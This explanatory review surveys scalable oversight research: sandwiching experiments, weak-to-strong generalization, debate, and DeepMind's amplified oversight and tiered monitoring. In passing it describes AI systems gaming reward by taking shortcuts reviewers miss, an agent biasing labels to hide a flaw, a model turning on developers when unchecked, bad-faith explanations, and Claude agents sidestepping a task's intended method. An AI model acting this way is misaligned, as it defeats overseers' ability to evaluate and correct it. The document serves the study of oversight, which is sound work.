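On MMLU, the assistant raised people's average confidence from 54% to 80% and their accuracy from 57% to 75%, so they went from slightly underconfident to somewhat overconfident. People's combined vote reached its maximum confidence of 99% on 84 MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were correct. On QuALITY, 88% of the 89 most confident answers were correct.

In one case, a participant had to say which style of leadership had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment. The participant followed others' recommendation to restart the conversation and ask about answer choices one at a time. The assistant wrongly said that authoritarian leadership had not produced the most work, and the participant chose democratic leadership. Asking again in a new conversation can expose when a model is guessing, but it helps much less when a model makes the same mistake each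 time.

Confident errors like these matter more to an overseer than the average score suggests. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) argues that debate can be useful even when it leaves some questions unsettled, as long as judges are not confidently wrong in ways that a debater can exploit. An overseer who knows which verdicts are doubtful can hold back the changes they apply to and let the others through. The group voting on MMLU could not have done this safely, because it was almost certain of most of its wrong answers.

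### What the experiment left untested

After each question, Anthropic showed participants the correct answer to help them see which strategies worked. Participants' accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, so this feedback probably did not inflate the scores much. But because of it, participants did not have to decide without an answer key when a method was reliable enough to use, which is one of the hardest parts of the job. Anthropic also told participants in the QuALITY instructions that the assistant alone would get fewer than three-quarters of the questions right, but someone supervising a system that outperforms every expert would have no such figure.

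The researchers acknowledged several other limits. Excluding the two strongest participants made it harder to see cases in which the assistant does not help. Asking the model directly shows only what it is inclined to say, which may be less than it knows. Multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the model's training probably included similar tasks, whereas oversight will matter most on work unlike anything in a model's training. The researchers did not think their results justified relying on simple chat to oversee more capable systems.

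The experiment measured how often a person using a fixed model reached the right answer. Nobody trained a model on those answers, so the experiment tested "use" but not "train". Anthropic thought that developers could probably do this training, given enough answers and a large enough model. But about a quarter of the assisted individuals' answers were wrong, and a model trained on them might learn to answer correctly, learn to repeat the mistakes, or do some of each. Researchers working on weak-to-strong generalization study which of these happens. The experiment therefore supports only part of the ability described in the paper's introduction. It showed that people with an assistant can produce better labels, but not that those labels would improve the model.

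### Later use of the definition

Debate researchers adopted the 2022 meaning. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes scalable oversight as trying to "empower a less capable evaluator to oversee a more capable model". It cites the 2016 and 2022 papers together for this description, as if they had defined the same problem. The "evaluator" could also be an AI, and Engels and colleagues later studied AI systems overseeing more capable ones.

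Researchers also kept using QuALITY to test oversight methods. Two studies in 2022 found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer the QuALITY questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* then tried free-form debates in which the debaters could quote the text and the judge could take part. It found that judges with limited access to the text could work out the truth.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, define scalable oversight in nearly the same words as Anthropic's introduction, giving labels, reward signals and critiques as examples of reliable supervision. However, they doubt that the usual tests measure it. They found that chat models' general capability had a correlation of 0.89 with their scores on QuALITY and 0.78 with their scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions whose creators intended it for scalable oversight experiments.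 For comparison, they cite a correlation of about 0.82 between math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. They concluded that work presented as scalable oversight often amounts to making models more capable.

Their figures come from models answering alone, so they do not weaken the 2022 finding that assisted people beat the model by ten points. But they suggest that a more capable assistant would raise the assisted score even if nobody became a better overseer. A comparison between two oversight methods is therefore hard to interpret unless both use the same model.

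Ren and colleagues also observed that researchers were increasingly using "scalable oversight" for process-based feedback, which judges the steps of a model's work as well as its result, and for improving models' performance in mathematics. A supervisor with an answer key can check a math result without being as capable as the model, so this usage can omit the condition that distinguished the 2022 definition.

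## Whether weak-to-strong generalization is part of scalable oversight

Anthropic's 2022 experiment left open what a model would learn from people's partly mistaken answers. A team at OpenAI studied a version of that question in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) and found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels usually outperforms the weaker model. Researchers disagree about how weak-to-strong generalization relates to scalable oversight. Some treat it as an alternative, some as a branch, and some as a way to test oversight methods. One group instead treats scalable oversight as a branch of weak-to-strong generalization.

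### A small model teaches a larger one

With no superhuman model to test on, Burns and colleagues put a small language model in the place of the human supervisor. For each task, they:

1. trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly;
2. trained a larger model, the student, on those labels; and
3. trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find the ceiling that perfect supervision could reach.

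They scored the result as performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the small teacher model gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. Scores of 88, 89 and 90 also give 0.5, although the student is only one point better than its teacher. PGR is negative if the student does worse than its teacher.

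Burns and colleagues expected the student to outperform its teacher because a large model has already learned much of what a task requires before being trained on it. The labels only have to show which of its abilities to use. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), a forum post with the same title as the paper, compares this to learning from a textbook full of typos. A student who considers only grammatical sentences cannot learn the typos, and so learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. The danger is that the student model instead learns to predict the labels the teacher would give, mistakes included. With unlimited training data, plain training on the labels should lead to this result and a PGR of 0.

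The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest with about ten million times as much initial training compute as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, such as commonsense reasoning and judging sentiment, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap with a GPT-2-level teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median was only about 25%. It rose to nearly 80% when the researchers added a confidence term, which rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions even when they contradict the teacher's.

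On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers, and for a given teacher it fell as the student got larger. Using a chain of models, with each one labeling examples for the next larger one, helped on chess but brought only small gains on the language tasks.

The worst results came from the preference data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when they were not much larger than their teachers. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, acknowledges that the confidence method does not work on this data. This kind of task is the closest of the three to RLHF, so Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. In a 2024 talk, Leike, a co-author, called this an argument by analogy, because people and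 small models make different mistakes.

That difference could make the problem either easier or harder. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did, which is encouraging. But Burns and colleagues warn that future models, having read a great deal of human writing, may imitate human mistakes more easily than today's students imitate a small model's mistakes. The students had also seen human-level work on similar tasks during their initial training. Future models would have no such examples of superhuman work, so their superhuman abilities might be harder to bring out.

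### Work since 2023

The basic effect has replicated better than the methods for strengthening it. The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to teach Llama 3 8B. The student beat its teacher on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. Most of the group's attempts to widen the margin failed. The confidence term beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the advantage was not statistically significant. EleutherAI points out that the term had little effect at this scale in OpenAI's experiments too.

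By late 2025, few people were working on the methods. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) put the number at the equivalent of 2 to 20 full-time researchers. The 2025 forum post reports that one author of the original paper had not been working on the approach, because it sometimes fails.

Theorists did more work on the effect, and they nearly always used OpenAI's name for it. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a paper on choosing weak supervisors, cites four papers from two major machine-learning conferences in 2025 with "weak-to-strong generalization" in their titles. Hase explains the idea behind one of them in *Scalable Reward Learning*. The teacher and student are simple networks with a random first layer, and the student is wider. The wider network learns the real pattern before it learns the teacher's noise, so it can avoid the noise if training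 stops early enough.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies the same kind of network. For a simple class of problems, it finds that the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error by a factor of 10 cuts the student's by a factor of about 100. For other problems or stopping times, the improvement can be smaller or disappear. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines whether the student needs any advantage over its teacher. In its first setting, the two are linear models of the same kind, and the student sees too few of the teacher's labels to reproduce the teacher exactly. If the effect can occur between equals, it is not specific to supervising a more capable system, which is the condition in the 2022 definition of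 scalable oversight.

Recent work on methods applies both labels to the same setup. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model critiques a stronger model's answers, and the strong model revises its answers in response. The weak model only has to point the revision in a useful direction, not solve the task or judge the whole answer. The method then filters for good critiques and trains the strong model to behave as it did with their help. The paper calls this "a scalable oversight setting" and also a promising path for weak-to-strong generalization.

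The largest reported gain came from Anthropic's 2026 automated research project, in which Claude agents recovered almost the whole gap. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) gives the technical account. One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78, estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example. Before training, it combines this estimate with the strong model's own prediction to correct the teacher's labels. This is the method that brought no significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's announcement describes it as the agents' most effective method, but others scored higher, so the best one may not have been tested in production.

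The announcement presents the project as work on scalable oversight, while the technical account calls the task "weak-to-strong supervision". This looser phrase covers any method that gets good performance from a strong model when only a weak supervisor is available. Wen and colleagues say they considered methods "with or without leveraging generalization", which explains the choice of term.

### Two approaches to one problem

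The best-known account of the relationship, Ansh Radhakrishnan's *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), appeared within days of OpenAI's paper. It calls them "two orthogonal approaches to the same problem", which is how to train a model well when people have trouble judging its work. Scalable oversight strengthens the overseer until it is more capable than the system it oversees, often by using that system in the process. Weak-to-strong generalization leaves the overseer weak and tries to make the stronger model generalize correctly from the overseer's imperfect labels.

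Burns and colleagues had made much the same distinction, describing scalable oversight techniques as improving people's ability to supervise and their own work as getting models to generalize beyond what people can supervise. Later writers often keep the distinction. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) uses "scalable oversight" for improving the training signal on tasks that are hard to judge, and treats generalization from easier tasks as another approach. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes scalable oversight as using AI to extend human judgment. Its list of methods includes AI critics, debate and recursive reward modeling, but not weak-to-strong generalization.

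According to Radhakrishnan, the two lines of research stayed separate partly for practical reasons. Oversight experiments need a weak model that can at least follow instructions, because otherwise it cannot judge a debate or use a critique. OpenAI's GPT-2-level teachers were far below that standard, and the large gap between them and GPT-4 made the generalization results interesting. Radhakrishnan thought researchers should treat the two as one field by the time models become dangerous, and should combine them freely.

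Leike also called the approaches complementary in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023). Either would be enough if it worked perfectly, but Leike expected developers to need both. In one combination, people could compare answers with an AI assistant's help, or judge debates, and developers could then use a weak-to-strong method to train a powerful reward model on those judgments. In another, people break a task into small parts and a reward model trained this way supervises each part. Developers could also apply the two approaches one after the other, in either order, or use generalization only for tasks where oversight is unavailable, such as those where checking an answer is no easier than producing one.

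In the remaining combinations, developers use one approach to train a model and the other to evaluate it. They could train the model with scalable oversight and evaluate it with a reward model that has generalized from human labels, or train it with weak-to-strong generalization and then see whether people with AI assistance can find problems in its behavior.

Leike preferred such checks to relying on generalization alone, which he described as a "leap of faith". Developers can measure how well a model generalizes on questions with known answers, but they have to assume the result carries over to the questions that matter most. A superhuman model would probably recognize when nobody can check it, and that would be a natural time for it to turn against its developers. EleutherAI reached a similar conclusion from its experiments. Results varied so much between tasks that someone has to verify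 that a model has generalized as intended, which requires a signal more reliable than unaided human judgment. Developers who rely on generalization will therefore probably still need some way to strengthen their overseers, if only for the final check.

### A test bed, a branch or the larger category

Some researchers object to treating weak-to-strong generalization as a rival technique to scalable oversight. OpenAI introduced the small teacher as an analogy for a human supervisor, so they see weak-to-strong generalization as a model of the problem that scalable oversight methods are supposed to solve. Anthropic's 2026 announcement supports this reading by describing weak-to-strong supervision as a proxy for scalable oversight, with the weak model standing in for people. Burns and colleagues also note that researchers could use their setup to compare scalable oversight methods with methods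 based on generalization.

The objection is right about the setup, but the name "weak-to-strong generalization" now covers more than that. Burns and colleagues define it as the phenomenon of the student outperforming its teacher. People also use the name for the experiment that measures this phenomenon and for techniques that strengthen it. The confidence term is clearly a technique, since a developer could use it now on labels from human reviewers. Without such an addition, "using weak-to-strong generalization" with human supervisors only means training a model on their labels and hoping it outperforms them, which developers already do.

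Others reply that weak-to-strong generalization is a research area within scalable oversight that studies when a student model learns what its teacher was meant to teach. Mallen and Belrose took this view in their work on cheap and expensive labels, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* reviews OpenAI's paper as one line of scalable oversight research. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025), a survey of seven alignment techniques, puts weak-to-strong generalization under "Scalable Oversight" along with debate and iterated amplification.

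Dung and Mai's own analysis partly undermines that grouping. When they consider which techniques could work together, they put weak-to-strong generalization with RLHF because both mainly bring out abilities a model acquired in its initial training. They say debate and iterated amplification instead assume that a model gains abilities and becomes aligned in the same process. The 2025 forum post gives another reason for the distinction, describing weak-to-strong generalization as iterated amplification without the amplification. The strong model learns directly from the weak model's labels, without the weak model first being given a team of assistants.

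Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) reverse the relationship in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, where they say scalable oversight can be seen as one approach to weak-to-strong generalization. In this approach, a weak model or person gives rewards to a strong model, unlike in approaches such as fine-tuning (further training on labeled examples). On that account, OpenAI's original experiment is weak-to-strong generalization but not scalable oversight, because its strong models learned from labels.

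The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety similarly includes in its weak-to-strong generalization category a paper on debate and the paper by Engels and colleagues, which has "scalable oversight" in its title and is about weak models overseeing strong ones. In that setup, no model has to generalize from weak labels. Sudhir and colleagues' account has the same problem. They say scalable oversight can also mean a mechanism for catching a model that says or does something bad while it is in use. Such a mechanism might not involve training any model, so it is hard to see how it could be an approach to generalization.

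### Four definitions applied to the method

People who count weak-to-strong methods as scalable oversight can cite older definitions, which are often broader than Radhakrishnan's. Four of these definitions differ on whether such methods qualify.

The 2016 definition includes weak-to-strong generalization most easily. Amodei and colleagues worried about "bad extrapolations from limited samples", and a method that helps a model extrapolate well from poor labels directly reduces that danger. The fit is imperfect because their main proposal assumed a few correct evaluations, while OpenAI's student models got many labels of doubtful quality. But the 2016 paper also suggested learning from noisy hints.

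The 2018 paper on recursive reward modeling used "scalable oversight" more narrowly, to mean training an agent on sparse human feedback. This definition seems to fit OpenAI's experiment better than the situation the experiment represents. In the experiment, a small model turns a limited set of correct answers into a large supply of labels. But the small model stands in for a person who can supply plenty of labels, though not very good ones. The definition would cover a weak-to-strong method used to get by with fewer labels, which Leike mentions as a possible use.

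The introduction to Anthropic's 2022 paper calls for reliable supervision. Under that wording, whether weak-to-strong generalization counts as scalable oversight depends on what the student does. If the student is an agent that writes code, it writes good code even though its supervision remains unreliable. If the student is a reward model, it goes on to supervise other models, and its rewards may be more reliable than the labels it learned from. Burns and colleagues hoped for this kind of use, with superhuman reward models and safety classifiers helping to align other systems, but their results were worst on reward modeling.

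The definition Shlegeris used in 2024, which is about assessing whether an AI's action is good, divides the cases the same way. It leaves out a method that only makes the company's coding agent write better code. It covers training an automated reviewer on the company's 200 imperfect verdicts, because if the reviewer generalizes well, it gives the company a useful opinion on each of the 9,800 changes that nobody read.

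Weak-to-strong generalization counts as scalable oversight under the 2016 definition whatever the student does, under the 2018 definition when labels are scarce, and under the other two when the student is a judge.

### When better training amounts to better labels

Even the narrow definition, which limits scalable oversight to strengthening the supervision signal, may not exclude weak-to-strong methods. Some researchers who object to grouping the two together concede that a method could help the student generalize by producing better labels, and that this would count as strengthening the signal.

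The confidence term shows how thin the line is. It looks like a change to how the student learns. EleutherAI points out that, in its simplest form, it is equivalent to training the student on a different label:

new label = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's current answer

Here, α sets the weight given to the student's prediction, which is rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the teacher assigns a 30% probability to "yes", the student's prediction rounds to 1 ("yes"), and α is 0.5. The new label is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, so it now favors "yes" even though the teacher's probability is still 30%. The agents' method that scored 0.78 corrects labels more explicitly, by computing new ones and training the student on them.

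Both methods count as scalable oversight if the term means improving the labels, but not if it means improving the overseer. Radhakrishnan's description includes both making the signal stronger and amplifying the overseers until they are more capable than the system, and only the second phrase excludes these methods. Amplifying the overseers is the better criterion, because the corrections in these methods come partly from the model under supervision. This does no harm if the model's opinions are sincere, but a coding agent that wanted to hide a flaw in a code change would push the label on that change toward "sound", and the correction would help it. EleutherAI raises a related worry about repeatedly training a fresh copy of the student on the student's own labels. After many rounds, the student might settle on whatever pattern comes most naturally to it, whether or not that pattern relates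 to the task.

### One protocol under five accounts

Radhakrishnan gives an example that combines the approaches. A person compares two answers from a language model and may first ask the model to critique both. The person chooses one and states how confident they are. The developers then train a reward model either on the confident choices alone or on all the choices with a confidence term added.

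| Account | The critiques | The confidence step |
|---|---|---|
| Two complementary approaches (Radhakrishnan, Leike) | Scalable oversight | Weak-to-strong generalization |
| Weak-to-strong generalization as a model of the problem | Part of a scalable oversight method | Part of the same method |
| Weak-to-strong generalization as a branch (Dung and Mai) | Scalable oversight | Scalable oversight, in its weak-to-strong branch |
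| Scalable oversight as a branch (Sudhir and colleagues) | Scalable oversight, so also weak-to-strong generalization | Weak-to-strong generalization |
| Two families under a wider heading (Hase) | Better evaluation | Better generalization |

On the second account, weak-to-strong generalization would come in only if researchers tested the protocol with a small model in place of the person.

The first account seems the most useful for describing the protocol, because it separates two changes that the developers made and could have made independently. But it fits poorly with the version that keeps only confident choices. Discarding the doubtful ones gives the student fewer but more accurate labels, which strengthens the signal without making the person a better judge. Radhakrishnan counts this as the weak-to-strong part, which again suggests that the distinction depends more on the overseer's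 ability than on the quality of the labels.

### Easy questions, hard questions and wider headings

Burns and colleagues also described a related problem they called easy-to-hard generalization. The supervisor labels easy examples reliably but cannot label hard ones at all, so the student has to extend what it learned from the easy ones. The company would face this problem if its reviewers were always right about simple code changes but could not judge complicated ones.

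Hase's slides summarize 2024 experiments in which researchers trained Llama 2 70B on easy questions and tested it on harder ones. The questions ranged from third-grade science to college-level subjects, and the researchers measured difficulty in seven ways. Training on easy questions usually gave between 70% and 100% of the benefit of training on hard ones. Hard questions cost more to label and are mislabeled more often, so collecting easy data may sometimes be the better choice.

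Hase groups these experiments with weak-to-strong generalization but notes that stopping training early is very important when the teacher makes mistakes, because the student could otherwise learn them. It makes no difference when the labels are correct and merely easy, as long as the developers take other standard precautions against overfitting. Burns and colleagues found that stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points on their language tasks, but finding that moment required the correct answers, so no one could use this method in practice. Easy-to-hard generalization is also closer to the 2016 definition, since the student learns from correct judgments on part of the data and none on the rest.

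Radhakrishnan doubts that "easy" and "hard" are the right categories. People can judge work in some difficult fields quite well because they have put more effort into them. Designing secure cryptography may be as hard as research on making AI safe, but people know much more about checking it. Developers could train a model on challenging work they can judge and hope it applies the same standards in a similar field they can't judge. The model would then have to generalize between subjects of the same difficulty, which Radhakrishnan expects to be easier than generalizing from easy work to hard work.

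Some researchers use broader terms. Engels and colleagues write of "weak-to-strong oversight" when a less capable model oversees a more capable one. Hase uses "scalable reward learning" to cover two current frameworks, scalable oversight ("improve our evaluation ability") and weak-to-strong generalization ("just generalize correctly"). Hase's slides also use "scalable oversight" for the original problem that both frameworks address, which may be why Hase wanted another name for the whole. "Scalable reward learning" fits reward models well, but it is less suited to monitoring, where an overseer may stop a bad action without teaching a model anything.

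### The comparisons a paper has to make

In practice, the choice of account most affects what researchers compare their methods with. If the two approaches belong to separate fields, a paper on AI critics only has to show that people judge better with the critic than without it, and a paper on generalization only has to beat plain training on weak labels. Radhakrishnan argues that a paper on either approach should also compare its method with the other, or with a combination of the two.

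Suppose the company trains an automated reviewer on its staff's verdicts and tests it on a set of changes, half of them flawed. Suppose also that the staff alone are right 60% of the time, and that the same model would score 90% if trained on correct verdicts.

| Automated reviewer's accuracy (%) | Plain training | With a confidence term |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts from staff alone | 66 | 75 |
| Verdicts from staff with an AI critic | 76 | 78 |

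A paper on the critic could truthfully report a gain of 10 points, and a paper on the confidence term a gain of 9. Only the full table shows that the critic adds just 3 points if the company already uses the confidence term, which costs almost nothing. The critic may still be worth having, because it also helps staff with the changes they read themselves. Better oversight could also increase the benefit of generalization. In Oliveira and Paquette's idealized networks, whenever the teacher's error falls, the student's falls by a larger proportion, so a better overseer would make generalization more valuable.

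PGR can mislead in such a comparison. Suppose the critic raises the staff's accuracy from 60% to 72%. If 72% is the baseline, the best automated reviewer in the table, at 78%, has a PGR of (78 − 72) / (90 − 72), or about 0.33. The reviewer that scored 75% without the critic has a PGR of 0.5, measured from the 60% baseline. The better system gets the lower score because its supervisors improved. Using the unaided staff's 60% as the baseline for both gives 0.6 and 0.5, which ranks them correctly.

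A third comparison is with how well the strong model does the task when simply prompted. If it already does well, the weak supervisor contributed very little. Burns and colleagues found that, for their largest models, showing the model five correctly labeled examples worked about as well on many language tasks as training it on correct labels. The abilities they were trying to bring out were therefore fairly easy to elicit.

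Wen and colleagues made all three kinds of comparison. They tuned four earlier methods by hand. One was plain training on weak labels. Another, which Radhakrishnan would class as scalable oversight, trains the strong model to write critiques that help its weak teacher. They also tested the strong model with a carefully written prompt and no training. Most of these baselines had a PGR of only about 0.2.

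Their project also shows that what counts as cheating depends on the problem chosen. On the coding task, the student was supposed to learn from a weak teacher which programs were correct. Some of the Claude agents instead wrote tests and ran the programs, which gave them the answers without using the teacher or the student. Anthropic disqualified these entries, which was reasonable in a study of how to learn from weak supervision, although running tests is one of the first things to try for a company that wants to know whether its code works.

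## Google DeepMind's "amplified oversight"

Google DeepMind uses the term "amplified oversight" for part of what others call scalable oversight. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, an August 2024 post summarizing their team's research, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan described its aim as supervising any one situation almost as well as a person with a complete understanding of why the AI system produced its output, even if the system has a very broad range of superhuman abilities. They noted that other researchers often call this scalable oversight, but they wanted to make clear that it "does not necessarily include scaling to large numbers of situations", as monitoring does.

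If the company's reviewers cannot follow why the agent wrote a particular code change the way it did, helping them judge that change would be amplified oversight. Helping them find time to review the other 9,999 changes would not necessarily count, although Shlegeris considers the shortage of reviewers' time the central case of scalable oversight.

### What the ideal overseer knows

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025), which sets out DeepMind's plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), added a condition. The oversight should be as good as a human could provide if they understood all the reasons for the output and also had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision. The ability to reflect matters because people can have all the relevant facts and still judge badly. Both conditions come from informed oversight, which the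 paper describes as knowing everything the AI knew and always endorsing its outputs correctly. Amplified oversight limits that goal to one input and one output at a time.

The paper's example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which defeated the world's best players. A person who watches it make a strange move cannot easily tell whether the move is good. The definition refers to what that person would say if they understood everything that led AlphaGo to the move and could think about it for as long as they liked. It therefore compares a real verdict with a counterfactual one.

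AlphaGo illustrates the difficulty but is a weaker example of the need for the method, because a game of Go ends with a winner, and developers can train a system on an automatic check where one exists. In another of the paper's examples, which has no such check, an AI writes a legal contract of several thousand pages, and even expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that it does what their clients wanted. A second AI, trained to find flaws, could point to a few bad lines that a person could judge quickly. The lawyers' difficulty is partly the effort of reviewing one contract, so the definition covers the effort of judging a single case, though not that of judging many.

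Shah and colleagues use "reasons" to mean anything in the system or its training that could in principle predict the output, including things the AI cannot put into words, like a person's unconscious biases. The term does not cover facts about the outside world that the AI lacked. If an AI designs a compound that turns out to be destructive in a way it did not foresee, Shah and colleagues class the result as a mistake and expect informed oversight to miss it.

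The ideal overseer can therefore approve something harmful. If the coding agent knows that its change will break a rarely used feature, the ideal overseer knows too and rejects the change. If the change will fail next month because another company alters its service, and the agent had no way to know that, the ideal overseer approves it. If the agent overlooked a bug that is visible in the code, understanding the agent's reasons would not reveal it, but a reviewer with unlimited time to reflect would presumably find it. The condition added in 2025 therefore makes the standard much stricter for work such as programming and mathematics, where thought alone can expose an error.

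### Substitutes for the ideal verdict

Nobody can observe the ideal overseer's verdict, so in training, developers would instead use the verdict a real person reaches through a protocol such as debate. The case for trusting that verdict depends on the protocol's rules, which should make honest explanation the best strategy for the participating AI systems. Shah and colleagues contrast this with simply asking an AI to explain each output, which might produce a convincing explanation given in bad faith. They focus on debate partly because researchers can study its rules mathematically before superhuman AI exists.

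To test a protocol by experiment, researchers need answers that they know to be better than the judge's own. They can get these by putting the judge at a disadvantage:

- **Hiding information.** The judge sees only short quotations from a text that the AI debaters have read in full. This makes the AI's "reasons" concrete, since they are in the text. But the judge can still reason as well as ever, whereas future systems may also reason and persuade better than their overseers.
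- **Using a weaker AI as the judge.** This includes a gap in reasoning ability. But the judge may be too weak to follow the arguments, and the gap may not resemble the one between people and superhuman AI.
- **Using people who lack expertise or time.** Some AI outputs are already hard for such people to understand, and experts can supply the correct answers, as in sandwiching.

The tasks must also be hard enough that ordinary RLHF does not already solve them, but easy enough for current models to argue about usefully.

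Even a protocol that passes such tests could fall short of the ideal. Debate reduces a hard question to simpler ones, but people can be biased about simple questions too. Tired raters, for example, may prefer the longer answer. An overseer with unlimited ability to reflect presumably would not, so Shah and colleagues suggest modeling such biases and correcting for them. Someone would then have to decide which of the raters' preferences are biases and which are real values.

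An AI may also have good reasons that it cannot express. AlphaGo's move might rest on a pattern that has no short description, learned from an enormous number of games. The ideal overseer understands the pattern by definition, but a real judge hears only what the debaters can put into words. The paper says that amplified oversight should take such reasons into account, but does not explain how.

### Getting the signal, applying it and choosing where to use it

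Shah and colleagues divide the training of an aligned model into three parts:

| Part | Task | At the company |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified oversight | Get a good verdict on an output | Help a reviewer tell whether a change is sound |
| Guiding model behavior | Use such verdicts to improve the model | Train the agent on the reviewers' verdicts |
| Robust training | Find the inputs on which the model needs oversight | Look for unusual tasks on which the agent might write dangerous code |

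In one of the paper's scenarios, which is close to the company's own situation, an AI writes code and is rewarded according to how many of its changes the company deploys after human review. It learns to take shortcuts when the reviewers are unlikely to notice. The paper calls this specification gaming, meaning that training rewards the wrong thing. Amplified oversight is supposed to prevent it by giving shortcuts low ratings.

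Even if the reviewers caught every shortcut, so that the company deployed only good code during training, the AI might still have learned to get its changes deployed rather than to write good code, because both goals would have earned the same reward. The difference would show only later, perhaps when the reviewers started checking less. This is goal misgeneralization, and robust training is meant to prevent it by training the model on a wider range of inputs, including some designed to make it fail.

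Most of the 2016 problem falls outside amplified oversight. Work on guiding model behavior tries to get as much as possible out of a fixed supervision budget. A rater's choice between two answers conveys at most one bit of information (slightly more if ties are possible), however long the rater thought about it, so a model might learn more from written critiques. Robust training includes active learning, which Amodei and colleagues had also proposed. Training an agent well on very few correct verdicts would be progress on the 2016 version of scalable oversight, but not on amplified oversight.

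Generalization from poor labels does not fit neatly into any of the three parts. The paper discusses weak-to-strong generalization in its chapter on amplified oversight, but under a heading about "sidestepping" the improvement of human oversight. The techniques it considers change the model's architecture, training objective or optimizer, which sounds more like guiding model behavior, which also aims for good generalization from the signal. A similar hope appears in the chapter on robust training and monitoring, where cheap AI judges should ideally extend what they learn from simple cases to complex ones. The paper expresses more hope for improving the signal through debate than for controlling generalization well enough to rely on it.

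It is also unclear whether a reward model could provide amplified oversight by outperforming the people whose labels it learned from. The paper's extended abstract calls for an oversight "signal" of a certain quality, which a reward model might supply, but the main text calls for a human to provide the feedback.

### The last tier of monitoring

Although the name does not refer to scaling to many cases, Shah and colleagues also use amplified oversight to monitor deployed systems. They expect it to take too many resources to apply to every action, so a lightweight AI judge would review everything and pass the most suspicious or unclear cases to more capable monitors, with amplified oversight among the most resource-intensive. This is consistent with the definition because the earlier tiers handle the volume, while amplified oversight must give a reliable verdict on each case that reaches the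 last tier and cannot pass it on.

Suppose a judge that is cheap to run picks out 200 of the company's 10,000 changes for human review, and these include 90 of the 100 flawed ones. Unaided reviewers who miss a third of the flaws would stop 60 of them, and ideal overseers would stop all 90. If a worse judge's selection included only 50 flawed changes, the reviewers would stop about 33 and the ideal overseers 50. Unaided reviewers with the better judge would therefore stop more flaws than ideal overseers with the worse one.

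A further difficulty arises if the company uses the same kind of oversight to train the agent. The paper advises that monitoring should ideally use different techniques from training, because it is meant to catch the failures that training did not remove. An agent trained through debate might have learned to write flaws that debate does not expose, and a debate at the last tier would probably miss them too.

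The paper calls the whole arrangement "monitoring with efficient and scalable oversight". "Scalable" here means covering many cases, so amplified oversight and scalable oversight are different things in this paper.

### Checking facts with people and AI

The later DeepMind paper *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) uses "amplified oversight" and "scalable oversight" almost interchangeably. It defines amplified oversight as the challenge of combining humans and AI to supervise AI systems, even as those systems surpass human experts. Complementarity means that people and AI together judge better than either does alone.

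They tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters had judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the team treated the majority verdict as ground truth. The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, quote evidence and reach a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict, using the share of runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence.

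In the first round, 475 people recruited online judged the sentences without help. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, a majority vote among the people beat the AI. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest worked better than relying on either alone.

| Percentage of correct verdicts | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 uncertain ones |
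|---|---|---|
| People voting, without help | 80.6 | 71.3 |
| AI alone | 87.7 | 60.5 |
| AI, with unaided people deciding the uncertain ones | 89.3 | 71.3 |
| AI, with people who saw its evidence deciding the uncertain ones | 91.3 | 84.5 |

Before producing the last row, the team tested nine ways of showing people the AI's work, each with a separate group of about 70 people. Another group, working unaided, was right on 67.3% of the uncertain sentences. Showing only the search results and selected quotations raised accuracy to 73.3%, and no other version produced a statistically significant gain. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's own verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5%).

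When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they were right about 85% of the time on sentences the AI had judged correctly. On sentences it had judged wrongly, they did significantly worse than people without help. Offering a bonus for accuracy did not reduce this overreliance. The version closest to a debate, which showed a case for each verdict, scored lowest, at 64.9%, although this was not significantly below the unaided group. That version showed people twice as much text as any other, and the team had not trained the model to argue both sides.

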